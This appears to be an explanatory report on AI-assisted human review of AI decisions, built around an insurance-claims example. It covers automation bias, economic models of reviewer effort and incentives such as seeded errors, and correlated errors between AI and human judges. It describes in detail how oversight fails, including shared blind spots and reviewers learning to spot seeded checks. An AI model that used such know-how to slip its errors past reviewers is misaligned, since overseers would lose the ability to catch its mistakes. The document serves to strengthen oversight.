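# AI-assisted human review: cheaper oversight and the independence of the reviewer's judgment

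## What AI-assisted review is and where the saving comes from

In AI-assisted human review, a person checks one AI system's decisions with the help of another AI tool. Organisations use it when an AI system makes more decisions than their staff can check unaided, but human checks are still needed for legal, contractual or precautionary reasons. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires people to oversee AI systems in high-risk uses, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) notes that this oversight may itself rely on technology. The tool makes each check faster, but a person who relies on it may stop adding anything to the output of the two systems.

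An insurer might use an AI system, the first-stage AI, to read home-insurance files and pay or refuse each claim. A claims handler, helped by a second AI tool called the assistant, then reviews the decision and can reverse it. The assistant may be the same model as the first-stage AI with different instructions, a closely related model, or a model from another company. For example, the first-stage AI might refuse a householder's claim for water damage because the policy excludes slow leaks, when a plumber reports on page 41 of the sixty-page file that the pipe burst overnight. The refusal is wrong, and the handler has a few minutes to notice.

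### How much of the review the assistant does

Without help, the handler has to find the relevant documents, read them, look for a fault in the decision, reach a verdict and record it. Assistance levels differ in how many of these steps the assistant takes over.

At the lightest level, the assistant finds the exclusion clause, the plumber's report and the photographs, and offers no opinion on them. The handler no longer has to search for the evidence but still has to read it and decide whether an overnight burst counts as a slow leak. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this level with people who were fact-checking sentences from Google's Gemini model. The assistant also reached its own verdict, which the fact-checkers could not see. Search results and quoted evidence helped them when that verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

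With highlighting, the assistant also marks the line on page 41, which removes much of the reading. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) cites an experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting of legal complaints cut the time by 30% with no measured drop in quality. AI summaries alone saved no time, perhaps because a careful reader has to check a summary against the original, whereas a highlight is already in the original.

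The assistant can go further and write a critique, for example that the refusal is based on a slow leak while the plumber describes a sudden burst. The handler then only has to weigh that objection instead of looking for faults. If the real fault is elsewhere in the file, the handler will catch it only by searching the file anyway.

When the assistant recommends a verdict ("reverse the refusal"), the handler no longer has to form a first view. Worledge and colleagues built such a tool with the Superior Court of Los Angeles. The court's staff attorneys check debt-collection filings against more than a dozen legal requirements, spending about four minutes on each case. For each requirement, the tool recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and cites the passages it relied on. In a controlled study, law students with the tool were 25.9% faster and 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement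 than students without it.

Pre-filling puts the AI's verdict into the form before the handler opens it, so disagreeing takes more work than agreeing, which takes only a click. The AI may also pre-fill more than designers intend. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested a method in which the AI splits a task into parts, suggests answers where it is confident and leaves the uncertain parts to the person. On one set of factual questions, the AI filled in 96% of the parts and left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions.

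In the most automated arrangement, the assistant approves decisions and the handler checks only a sample, so no human sees most files. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) weighs the cost of reviewing an action against the expected harm of leaving it unreviewed. In its simplest case, an organisation should review everything if the harm exceeds the cost and nothing otherwise. An insurer that randomly samples one claim in twenty can expect to correct at most 5% of errors through human review, so the sample mainly serves to estimate the assistant's error rate.

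Most of the time saved in the Los Angeles study seems to have come from search. The students saved 30% to 34% of their time on four requirements that meant combing through pages for a particular fact, such as the date of the last payment. They saved 18% on tracing who had owned the debt, which takes more reasoning, and 7% on finding proof of the original agreement, which sits in one place, but neither of these two savings was statistically significant. The accuracy gain may not carry over to reviewing an AI's work, because the students were reviewing creditors' filings, so there was no first-stage AI whose mistakes the tool could repeat.

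### The cost of a reviewed decision

Two quantities describe how well a reviewer does. The catch rate is the share of the first-stage AI's errors that the reviewer detects. A false override is a correct AI decision that the reviewer wrongly reverses. Leaving false overrides aside for a moment, the basic accounting is:

expected cost per decision = review cost + (AI error rate × share of errors missed × loss per missed error)

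The share of errors missed is one minus the catch rate. In an invented example, the first-stage AI decides 1,000 claims and gets 5% of them wrong, which makes 50 errors. An unaided review costs $10 and catches 70% of errors, and each missed error costs $400. Assistance cuts the cost of a review by a quarter, after counting what the insurer pays for the tool. That reduction is close to the time saving in Los Angeles.

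| Arrangement for 1,000 claims | Review cost | Errors missed | Loss from missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | 50 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Unaided review, 70% caught | $10,000 | 15 | $6,000 | $16,000 |
| Assisted review, 70% caught | $7,500 | 15 | $6,000 | $13,500 |
| Assisted review, 50% caught | $7,500 | 25 | $10,000 | $17,500 |

If the catch rate holds, assistance saves $2,500. If it drops to 50%, the insurer pays $1,500 more than it did with unaided review, even though the review department's recorded costs fall by a quarter. The saving disappears if the catch rate falls by 12.5 percentage points, to 57.5%.

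Drops of that size do occur. Shi and colleagues gave 3,957 safety-related questions to committees of three people and, separately, to AI models. Unaided committees were right on 36.2% of the questions that Gemini got wrong, which is roughly a catch rate. Committees that used the split-task method with Gemini as the assistant were right on 21.8%. Their overall accuracy was still higher, at 64.5% against 62.5% for unaided committees, because they agreed with Gemini more often when it was right. The comparison is observational, and the questions were ones that models often get wrong, so the percentages would not carry over to an insurer, but the pattern might. An insurer that tracked only overall accuracy would then see an improvement and miss the drop in the catch rate.

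AI assistance doesn't necessarily lower the catch rate. In Los Angeles, students with the tool rejected 94% of the filings that asked for too much money, compared with 61% for students without it, though there were only 18 such filings.

False overrides add a second loss, equal to the share of AI decisions that are correct, times the share of those that the reviewer reverses, times the cost of each reversal. If the handler wrongly reverses 2% of the 950 correct decisions at $100 each, this adds $1,900. Assistance can reduce this loss too. For minor defects, the unaided students in Los Angeles accepted only 69% of the valid filings, while the assisted students accepted 82%.

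### Why cheap decisions put pressure on review

Suppose the first-stage AI decides a claim for ten cents. Nearly the whole cost of handling the claim is now the $10 review, so a rival that drops the review can undercut every firm that keeps it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) presents a general model in which the cost of automating a task falls with computing power, while the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time. In the model, a task is safe to automate only if the machine costs less than the worker's wage and verification costs less than the firm is willing to spend on it, which depends on liability. When someone else bears the harm, firms cut verification spending sharply, and it becomes rational for each firm to deploy unchecked systems.

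If householders whose claims are wrongly refused seldom appeal, the insurer may bear only $100 of each $400 loss. Catching 35 errors per 1,000 claims then saves it $3,500, but the reviews cost it $10,000, so it would stop reviewing if left to itself. The people who do the checking can have a similar incentive. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who weigh their own effort against their own stake in the outcome, and shows that they may rationally check less than their employer would want.

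Assisted review is the usual response to this pressure. If human time makes checking expensive, a tool that saves human time should keep checking affordable. In the example, $7.50 per review is still far too much for an insurer that bears a quarter of the loss, so either the tool has to save much more or the law has to make the insurer bear more of the harm. Firms that want a much larger saving tend to move towards pre-filled verdicts and spot checks, where two objections are strongest.

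### Shared errors and dependent reviewers

The assistant may make the same mistakes as the system under review. Error correlation is the degree to which two judges are wrong on the same cases, beyond what chance would produce. A correlation of zero means that knowing where one judge erred gives no hint about where the other did, and one means that they err on exactly the same cases. Suppose the assistant, working alone, would also misjudge 5% of claims. With no correlation, both systems would be wrong on the same two or three claims in 1,000. With a correlation of 0.6, they would both be wrong on about 31, so the assistant would agree with about 31 of the 50 wrong decisions that the handler is there to catch.

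Shi and colleagues measured an overlap of 0.6 between Gemini and Anthropic's Sonnet, two models from different companies. People and models overlapped less, at 0.41. The gap was wider in *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), where people and four AI models tried to spot synthetic images in legal evidence. The models' correctness correlated at 0.66 to 0.84 with one another, while people's correlated at only 0.26 to 0.34 with any one model. Catalini and colleagues argue that checking AI with AI lowers the apparent cost of verification and makes more work look verified, while errors that both systems share go undetected.

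The other objection is that overseeing AI weakens the abilities people need to do it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue this in a position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. In their account, people who approve one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve, and people who see the machine's answer before forming their own give answers closer to it. Over a longer period, people who no longer do the underlying work themselves lose the skill to judge it.

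Much of this worry goes back to cockpit research on automation bias, psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. The classic experiment is in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an 80-student study of the same design in detail. The students did a simulated flight task with 100 events that required a response, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that their gauges could not.

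Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of the six events that it did not flag, and students with it to 65%. In six other cases the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and on average the students followed it in about four. Skitka calls the missed events omission errors and the wrongly followed instructions commission errors. In the claims office, an omission error is a bad refusal that the assistant does not flag and the handler lets through, which lowers the catch rate. If the assistant objects to a sound decision and the handler reverses it, that is both a commission error and a false override.

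Yet students with the aid did better overall, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for students without it. Whether such an aid is worthwhile depends on how much harm errors on the six silent events cause, which is the loss term in the accounting above. In a follow-up with 144 students, neither a second crew member nor an on-screen prompt to verify reduced omission or commission errors. Teaching students about the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

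### Checking a decision and taking advice

Skitka's students were doing a task themselves with advice from a machine, not reviewing anyone's decisions. Gaube and colleagues call these two situations the task layer and the oversight layer. A radiologist who reads a brain scan with the help of AI flags works in the task layer, and a senior radiologist who audits the resulting diagnoses works in the oversight layer. One person can fill both roles, which is partly why the literature conflates them. Most of the research is about the task layer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes existing work as concentrated on human-AI decision-making and aimed at helping users understand the AI.

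Applying results about advice to checking requires care. A person who takes advice has to produce an answer, whereas a reviewer who does nothing lets the AI's decision stand. A handler who approved all 1,000 claims unread would be right 95% of the time and make no false overrides, but would have a catch rate of zero. AI errors also tend to be much more common in experiments than the one in twenty that this handler meets, and it may be harder to stay alert for rare errors. Finally, a typical advice experiment has only one AI, so its results are much more relevant to how the handler treats the assistant than to how the handler treats the decision under review.

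People can do fairly well at checking an AI's output yet respond to its advice in much the same way whether it is right or wrong. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos, said how far they agreed with an AI judge's output, and could then revise their own ratings. Some of the AI's outputs contained planted errors. The experts agreed less with a planted error than with a correct output 77% of the time, but they revised 21% of their ratings after planted errors and 17% after correct outputs. The revisions alone would have suggested that the experts could barely tell good output from bad.

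In assisted review, a person checks one AI's work while a second AI advises them. Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers did this with AI-written sentences, and the claims handler does it with a refusal. The handler can trust either the refusal or the assistant too much. If both systems misjudge burst pipes in the same way, the assistant's advice will look like a second opinion in favour of refusing.

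## Economic models of how hard a reviewer will check

A claims handler who misses the plumber's report may have stopped paying attention. Economists have also modelled a handler who is always attentive, knows how often the AI is wrong, and checks only as much as is worthwhile to them. This handler can also approve files without reading them. The models give fairly definite predictions about what happens when checking becomes easier, the AI improves, or the insurer changes how it pays handlers.

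### Doing the work, checking it or signing it off

In Huang and colleagues' model, a worker chooses d, the probability of handing a task to the AI instead of doing it by hand, and s, the effort put into checking the AI's output. Both range from 0 to 1. A worker who finds an error redoes the task from scratch.

A detection function, φ(s), gives the chance that a worker who puts in effort s finds an error when there is one. The chance is zero with no effort, and each extra unit of effort raises it by less than the one before, since a quick look already catches the obvious mistakes. A common form is φ(s) = 1 − exp(−αs), where α measures the worker's checking ability.

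A task can come out right in three ways: the worker does it correctly, the AI does it correctly, or the AI gets it wrong and the worker notices and repairs it. If p_w and p_a are the success rates of the worker and the AI, then:

P(success) = (1 − d) × p_w + d × p_a + d × (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × p_w

The costs follow the same branches. C_w is the cost of doing the task by hand, C_a the cost of running the AI (usually close to nothing) and C_v(s) the cost of checking:

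cost = (1 − d) × C_w + d × [C_a + C_v(s) + (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × C_w]

The last term means that finding an error makes more work for whoever finds it. A handler who spots the burst pipe has to decide the claim again.

The worker and the institution both gain from success, lose from failure and bear some of the burden of the worker's effort, but in different proportions. In the paper's main numerical example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution, and the institution counts only 30% of the worker's effort as a burden on itself. The worker therefore checks less than the institution would like.

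For any given checking effort, the worker's payoff is linear in d, so the worker always does best by delegating everything or nothing. That leaves three kinds of behaviour: manual work, unchecked delegation and checked delegation. The switch from manual work to delegation is abrupt, because a tiny change in the worker's ability or in the AI can move d from 0 to 1. The change from unchecked to checked delegation is normally gradual, with effort rising from zero as checking ability grows. Effort jumps instead if a little checking finds almost nothing, as when a handler has to read most of a file before any fault shows.

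Because the switch is abrupt, better checking ability can lower the quality of the work. In an example calculated from the paper's formulas and parameters, the AI succeeds on 65% of tasks and the worker on 75%. A worker who is fairly quick at manual work (0.75 on the paper's efficiency scale) does everything by hand when their checking ability is 0.24. At 0.26, checked delegation becomes slightly more attractive, so the worker hands everything over, catches about 23% of the AI's errors and has a success rate of 71%. The value of the work to the institution drops from 7.1 to 6.3, below the paper's pass mark of 6.4, and doesn't return to the manual level until checking ability reaches about 0.38. The switch is still rational for the worker, because the effort saved is worth more to them than the accuracy lost.

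A better AI can also lower the success rate. A slightly quicker worker who is very poor at checking works by hand when the AI is right 65% of the time. If the AI improves to 70%, this worker delegates everything without checking, and the success rate falls from 75% to 70%. Time pressure makes this worse. When Huang and colleagues cap the time available, some workers can no longer do the task by hand as they otherwise would, and those who are poor at checking delegate without checking instead.

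The paper tests none of this on real behaviour, though it fits the model to one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays. The success rate was 44.7% for the clinician alone, 36.8% for the AI alone and 39.5% for the clinician with the AI. From these figures, the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors and, according to the model, would have done better working alone. But Huang and colleagues first removed the cases in which the clinician appeared to overrule a correct AI, because the model does not include false overrides. The model also assumes that the worker's second attempt is independent of the AI's output, an assumption that would be undermined if the worker and the AI tend to make the same errors.

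### A worked example of checking effort

In claims review, the first-stage AI has already decided every file, and the handler seldom has time to start afresh. The handler's remaining choice is how hard to check the AI's decision. A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, shows how that choice changes when checking becomes easier and when the AI improves.

Let the AI be right with probability q. Effort s catches an error with probability 1 − exp(−as) and costs the handler k per unit. Each caught error is worth B to the handler, in pay, reputation or conscience. The handler chooses s to maximise:

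(1 − q) × B × [1 − exp(−as)] − ks

Effort rises until one more unit brings in just what it costs, which happens when a(1 − q)B × exp(−as) = k. The term exp(−as) is the share of errors missed, so the catch rate the handler chooses is:

catch rate = 1 − k / [a(1 − q)B], or zero if that is negative

Set a = 3 and B = $10.

| Cost of effort (k) | AI accuracy (q) | AI errors per 1,000 decisions | Catch rate | Errors missed | Handler's effort cost |
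|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 90% | 100 | 67% | 33 | $366 |
| $0.50 | 90% | 100 | 83% | 17 | $299 |
| $0.50 | 98% | 20 | 17% | 17 | $30 |
| $0.50 | 99% | 10 | 0% | 10 | $0 |

Halving the cost of effort halves the number of missed errors. The handler also spends less in total, because the lower cost per unit of effort outweighs the extra effort. When the AI's accuracy then rises from 90% to 98%, it makes a fifth as many errors, but the number missed stays the same.

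Multiplying the AI's error rate by the share missed shows why:

undetected error rate = (1 − q) × k / [a(1 − q)B] = k / (aB)

As long as the handler makes any effort to check, a more accurate AI leads to less checking and the same number of undetected errors. The only gain is the saved effort, worth $269 per 1,000 decisions here. Once the AI's error rate falls below k/(aB), which is 1.7% at the lower cost, the handler stops checking and the final error rate equals the AI's.

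The exact cancellation comes from the exponential curve. Huang and colleagues also use the detection function 1 − 1/(1 + as), in which the last few errors are harder to find. With that curve and k = $0.50, the same improvement in the AI cuts missed errors from about 41 per 1,000 to 18, a fall of about 56%, compared with an 80% fall in the AI's own errors.

The value of B matters as much as the cost of effort. An insurer that lost $400 on each missed error would want the handler in the first row to catch more than 99% of errors. But a catch is worth only $10 to the handler, who therefore checks just hard enough to catch 67%.

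### When the assistant does some of the checking

An assistant can change this calculation in two ways. If it fetches the policy clause and the plumber's report, it makes the handler's effort easier or more productive, and missed errors fall in proportion to k/a. If it also flags bad decisions itself, it removes some errors before the handler starts looking, which has the same effect on the handler as a more accurate AI.

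Suppose the assistant in the first row flags half of the AI's errors and the handler accepts those flags without further work, leaving 50 errors per 1,000. With less left to find, the handler's own catch rate drops from 67% to 33%, and 33 errors still get through, the same number as with no assistant. This is effort crowd-out, the fall in a reviewer's own checking when an AI supplies an opinion. It can happen without bias or laziness, because the handler is right that there is less to find.

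The result gets worse if the handler overrates the assistant. Suppose it flags only 20% of errors, perhaps because it shares the first-stage AI's blind spots, but the handler believes it flags 50%. Eighty errors remain, the handler catches a third of them, and 53 get through. If the assistant also halved the handler's cost of effort, only 27 would get through, fewer than with no assistant. So the benefit of an assistant that both finds evidence and gives verdicts depends on which effect is larger and on how well the handler knows the assistant's weaknesses.

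Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, build a more general model around this dependence on beliefs. Their worker has a fixed amount of capacity and decides how much to spend on each project. If the worker judges the AI accurately, a more capable AI always improves total output, because effort saved on one project goes into another. The worked example above leaves out that benefit. It gives no value to the handler's $269 of saved effort, which an insurer could put towards more claims.

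If workers overrate the AI, however, they reduce their effort too much, and over some range a more capable AI lowers total output. If they underrate it, output still rises, but more slowly. Huang and colleagues find a similar asymmetry. When workers in their model believe that a 65%-accurate AI is 70% accurate, AI assistance lowers quality for a wider range of workers.

Experience may not correct such beliefs. Qi and Wang cite a 2026 model by Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan in which people supervising a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, partly because they don't explore enough. A handler who leaves most files unopened would have the same problem, since an approved error in an unopened file looks just like an approved correct decision.

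### Paying people to stay attentive

If handlers check too little because a catch is worth too little to them, the insurer can try to raise that value, B. In the worked example, the insurer must raise B from $10 to $50 to keep the catch rate at 67% as the AI improves from 90% to 98%. The required B is proportional to 1/(1 − q), so it grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025) that the pay needed to keep a reviewer vigilant rises as the AI gets more reliable, because a reviewer whose AI seldom fails spends nearly all their effort on output that was already right. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, firms may respond by delaying adoption of the AI, relying on it entirely and accepting occasional failures, or preferring a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.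 Any of these can be rational even where a person and an AI together would produce the best result.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) generalises the result. In its model, an employer can see whether the final answer is right but not how much effort the reviewer makes. The AI errs with probability p, and the share of those errors that the reviewer catches depends on effort. If the reviewer is risk-neutral, caring only about average pay, and pay is linear in the number of correct answers, then expected pay per task must be at least C/p, where the constant C depends on the effort required.

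The reward needed to make a reviewer check carefully rises quickly as the AI's errors become rarer. Suppose the AI errs with probability p, and a reviewer who exerts effort e catches a share e of the errors and bears a cost of e²/2 dollars. If the insurer pays a reward R for every correct decision, the reviewer chooses e = pR. To get an 80% catch rate, the insurer has to pay $16 per correct decision when the AI errs 5% of the time and $80 when it errs 1% of the time. The effort costs the reviewer 32 cents in both cases. Nearly all the money rewards decisions that the AI had already got right. At the 1% error rate, a reviewer who approved everything unread would collect the reward on 99% of decisions.

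Random audits have the same problem. If an insurer audits one claim in twenty and pays the reviewer for correct results, most of the audited claims will be ones the AI got right, so the reviewer can pass the audit without having read them. Fining the reviewer $80 for each wrong decision would give the same incentive much more cheaply, but the model assumes pay can't be negative, and few employers could impose such a fine anyway.

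Yin and colleagues then allow almost any rule based on accuracy, including bonuses for high overall scores and checks of agreement between reviewers. Expected pay still grows without limit as the AI's error rate p falls, but its lower bound grows much more slowly, in proportion to log(1/p) for a risk-neutral reviewer. If p falls from 5% to 0.05%, the bound linear in 1/p is multiplied by 100 and the logarithmic one by about 2.5.

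Even that bound is limited, because its proof requires one payment rule to work at every error rate. An insurer that knew its AI erred on exactly 1% of claims could pay the reviewer about $98 for each batch of 100 claims returned with no mistakes. In the simple case, this would also produce an 80% catch rate, at about 80 cents per claim instead of $80. But the insurer would have to establish the right answer to all 100 claims before paying, and if it could do that cheaply, it would have little need for the reviewer.

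Another option is a bounty on caught errors, which pays for corrections rather than correct results. At a 1% error rate, $80 for each confirmed correction produces the same effort and costs the insurer an average of 64 cents per claim. The insurer needs to confirm only the decisions that the reviewer reversed. The weakness is that payments become large and rare when errors are rare. At an error rate of 0.1%, the bounty would have to be $800, and a reviewer would earn it less than once in a thousand claims. A risk-averse reviewer would want even more, and one who has gone months without a payment may stop believing it will come.

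### Seeded errors

As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose keeping the bounty but no longer making it depend on the AI's own mistakes. The employer plants known mistakes, which they call sentinel tasks, in the review stream and pays a bonus for each one the reviewer corrects. In the claims office, the insurer might take a valid claim, replace the AI's approval with a refusal and see whether the handler reverses it.

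If a share ρ of tasks are seeded errors, the reviewer chooses effort so that:

ρ × u(bonus) × h′(e) = c′(e)

Here u(bonus) is what the bonus is worth to the reviewer, h′(e) is the extra chance of catching an error from slightly more effort, and c′(e) is the burden of that extra effort. The equation does not include p, the AI's natural error rate. In the simple case it reduces to e = ρ × bonus, so seeding 5% of tasks with a $16 bonus gives the 80% catch rate whether the AI errs on one claim in twenty or one in a million. The average cost is 64 cents per claim, the same as with the bounty, but the reviewer receives payments regularly. The employer also pays for making the seeds and for the time people spend on them.

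Yin and colleagues tested the method in simulations of data labelling, where the goal was to estimate quantities such as voters' approval of a candidate's message. It matched the alternatives' precision for roughly 80% less money on survey data and 70% less on protein data. The simulated labellers chose their effort by the model's equation, or in one variant responded 25% to 75% as strongly as it predicts, so these are the savings the scheme can achieve if people behave in roughly that way.

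The weakness of seeding is that reviewers may learn to recognise the seeds. A reviewer checks an ordinary file because it might be a seed, so the probability they assign to that replaces ρ in the equation. If their ability to spot seeds halves that probability, their effort in the simple case also halves. If they can tell seeds from ordinary files at a glance, their effort on ordinary files falls to zero, but their scores on seeded errors stay excellent, so an employer watching those scores would not notice the problem.

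How easily people can spot seeds depends on how the employer makes them. An artificial change to the AI's output may not look like a mistake the AI would make. Yin and colleagues prefer genuine, corrected past mistakes because these necessarily look like the AI's work, but a very accurate AI makes few of them. Past mistakes may also go out of date when the model is replaced. A handler who becomes good at spotting an old model's mistakes about slow leaks may not notice the new model's mistakes. If 5% of claims were seeded and the natural error rate were 1%, about 84% of the errors a handler meets would be planted, so practice would come mainly from the seeds.

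When decisions are yes or no, a reviewer could collect every bonus by reversing every decision without reading any of them. The model does not capture this because it assumes that reviewers never reverse a correct decision. A working scheme would therefore also need planted correct decisions, with a penalty or a lost bonus for reversing them.

### Holding back the AI

If better AI makes people check less, a firm might give the AI less authority or make it less accurate. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, work out when that would benefit the firm. In their model, a firm has several possible projects and doesn't know which is good. The AI finds out with probability E, at no cost. A human employee has to make an effort to find out, succeeds with probability e, and slightly prefers a different project from the one the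 firm would choose. The firm decides in advance whether the human or the AI has the final say.

When the AI has the final say, the human's findings matter only if the AI finds nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E. Effort is therefore worth (1 − E) × b to the human, where b is their benefit from their preferred project. When the human has the final say, effort is worth (1 − βE) × b, where β is the fraction of that benefit they would get from the AI's choice. Since β is at most 1, people with authority try at least as hard as people without it. In both cases, effort falls as E rises. Athey and colleagues describe the human as tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel" when the AI has authority, an idea that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua later tested on recruiters.

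Because effort falls, a moderately good AI can leave the firm worse off than no AI. In an example using the paper's simplest cost function, the AI has the final say and the employee's preferred project gives the firm 80% of the maximum payoff. With no AI, the firm earns 0.80. Its payoff falls to about 0.69 as E rises to 0.375, and returns to 0.80 only when E reaches 0.75. The example overstates human performance by assuming that the employee always finds the answer without an AI. Still, if effort is sensitive enough, a firm whose best available AI would lower its payoff below the no-AI level does better to use a weaker one or none.

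Athey and colleagues also describe an "antagonistic AI", which the firm deliberately biases towards projects that the human dislikes. An employee who has the final say will then work harder to avoid falling back on its suggestion.

Both ideas are hard to apply to claims review. A deliberately worse first-stage AI would wrongly refuse more householders and rely on the handler to correct those decisions. In the worked example, the handler's extra effort only keeps missed errors at k/(aB). A worse AI would reduce missed errors only if the handler's effort responded more strongly than it does there. Leaving the handler with real authority is easier to defend, because it raises effort without adding errors.

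There is a separate reason to keep some cases away from the AI, which is that the models so far treat checking ability as fixed. *The Institutional Window* (2026) uses a model in which people learn from dealing with the AI's failures and lose skill on cases they leave to it. To hold skill steady, they must work a minimum share of cases themselves:

minimum share = loss rate / (learning rate × AI failure rate + loss rate)

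If people learn from a failure ten times as fast as they lose skill through disuse, they must work half of all cases to maintain their skill when the AI fails 10% of the time. When it fails 2% of the time, they must work 83%, because there are fewer failures to learn from. The share would be lower if checking correct output also taught them something, but it would still rise with reliability unless they learned as much from checking correct output as from diagnosing a failure. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) likewise finds that allowing skill to respond to AI assistance can be enough to produce a productivity paradox.

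According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, Bastani and Cachon think organisations benefit from an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because people then know where to direct their effort. In the worked example, with k = $0.50 and an AI that errs at random on 2% of claims, the handler catches 17% of the errors and misses 17 per 1,000 claims. If all the errors instead fell within one recognisable fifth of the claims, such as those for water damage, the error rate there would be 10%. Checking those claims would be worthwhile, and the handler would catch 83% of the errors. Only about 3 errors per 1,000 claims would get through, even though the AI's overall accuracy would be unchanged.

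## Models of shared error and the value of a second opinion

A handler may read the whole file and still make the same mistake as the AI. If the policy's wording on slow leaks is confusing, the first-stage AI, the assistant and the handler may all misread it in the same way, and more effort won't help much. The effort models don't cover this problem, because in them a handler who checks hard enough will find almost any error. Statisticians, safety engineers and economists have models that do. These models hold effort fixed and calculate how much a second opinion is worth when two judges tend to be wrong about the same cases.

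### Two judges who can both be wrong

Suppose one judge is wrong on a share a of cases and another on a share b, and r is the correlation between their errors. Then:

P(both wrong) = ab + r × √[a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)]

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The second is the extra overlap that comes from correlation.

Suppose the first-stage AI is wrong on 5% of claims, and a handler who judges the same claims is wrong on 20%. When they disagree, a senior colleague settles the case correctly, so a wrong decision gets through only if both are wrong.

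| Correlation of errors | Both wrong, per 1,000 claims | Catch rate | Disagreements to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 80% | 230 |
| 0.2 | 27 | 45% | 195 |
| 0.4 | 45 | 10% | 160 |
| 0.46 (the maximum) | 50 | 0% | 150 |

With independent errors, 1% of claims end in an undetected wrong decision. With a correlation of 0.4, about 4.5% do, and the catch rate falls from 80% to about 10%, even though the handler is equally accurate in both cases. The insurer may not notice the difference, because the two judges disagree less often and agreement looks like a sign of quality.

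The senior colleague matters a lot here, because if the handler's verdict were final, 20% of claims would end up wrong whatever the correlation. If the errors were independent, for example, the handler would correct 40 of the AI's wrong decisions but reverse 190 of its correct ones. A low correlation is useful only if someone can tell who is right when the two disagree, or if the handler reverses the AI only on strong evidence.

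The correlation can't go above 0.46 in this example because two judges can't both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong. When a is smaller than b, the upper limit is √[a(1 − b) / (b(1 − a))]. A seemingly moderate correlation of 0.4 is therefore 87% of the way to complete dependence. If the AI erred on only 1% of claims, the limit would be about 0.20, and at a correlation of 0.2 the handler would catch almost none of its errors. A correlation is therefore hard to interpret without both error rates.

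Nuclear-safety engineers use a scale that avoids this difficulty. As Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, explain, a handbook method from 1983 gives the chance of a second error after a first one as:

k + d × (1 − k)

Here k is the normal error rate for the second action and d is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. A handler with k = 20% would miss 24% of the AI's errors at the handbook's "low" dependence (d = 5%) and 60% at "high" dependence (d = 50%). When the AI is more accurate than the handler, d is the correlation divided by its maximum.

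The handbook gives no documented basis for its values of d, but analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park estimated d for eight pairs of actions by student operators in a reactor simulator and got values from 20% to 100%. Each estimate rests on only one or two double failures, so the estimates mainly show that a few standard settings are unlikely to fit every case.

### Why separate judges make the same mistakes

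Two judges can have correlated errors without communicating. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, analyse software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays for a human reader. The reader and the software may both be likely to miss the same faint cancers, even if they examine each film separately. The share of cancers both miss is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of their miss rates across films. The covariance is positive when films that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *The impact of ‘difficulty’ variation on the probability of coincident failure*, describe models of backup software that use the same idea.

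Suppose that 10% of claims are hard. The AI is wrong on 41% of the hard claims and 1% of the others, while the handler is wrong on 65% and 15%. Their overall error rates are still 5% and 20%, and on any particular claim, an error by one doesn't make an error by the other more likely. But both are wrong on 28 claims per 1,000, instead of the 10 expected if their errors were independent across all claims, and the handler catches 44% of the AI's errors. The correlation between their errors is 0.21, and it arises entirely because the same claims are harder for both.

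This limits what an insurer can achieve by having the handler decide before seeing the AI's answer. Deciding first stops the AI from influencing the handler, but both can still misread a badly worded policy in the same way.

### Counting independent opinions

An insurer might hope to make up for correlated judges by using more of them. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as some smaller number of independent ones. If n judges are equally accurate and every pair has the same error correlation r, then:

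equivalent number of independent opinions = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

With r = 0.4, two opinions are worth 1.4 independent ones, five are worth 1.9 and ten are worth 2.2. No number of opinions can be worth more than 1/r, which is 2.5 here. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the same formula to nine AI judges and found that they were worth about 2.2 independent votes.

The formula describes the precision of averaged estimates of a quantity, such as the cost of repairing a ceiling. It is only a rough guide for yes-or-no verdicts, and it can understate how misleading unanimity is. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports simulations of panels in which each adviser is right 70% of the time. Fourteen such advisers would all be wrong about once in 20 million questions if they were independent, but about once in 66 if the hidden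 scores that determine their answers had a correlation of 0.5. Those unanimous errors would look like the most certain cases to anyone reading the verdicts.

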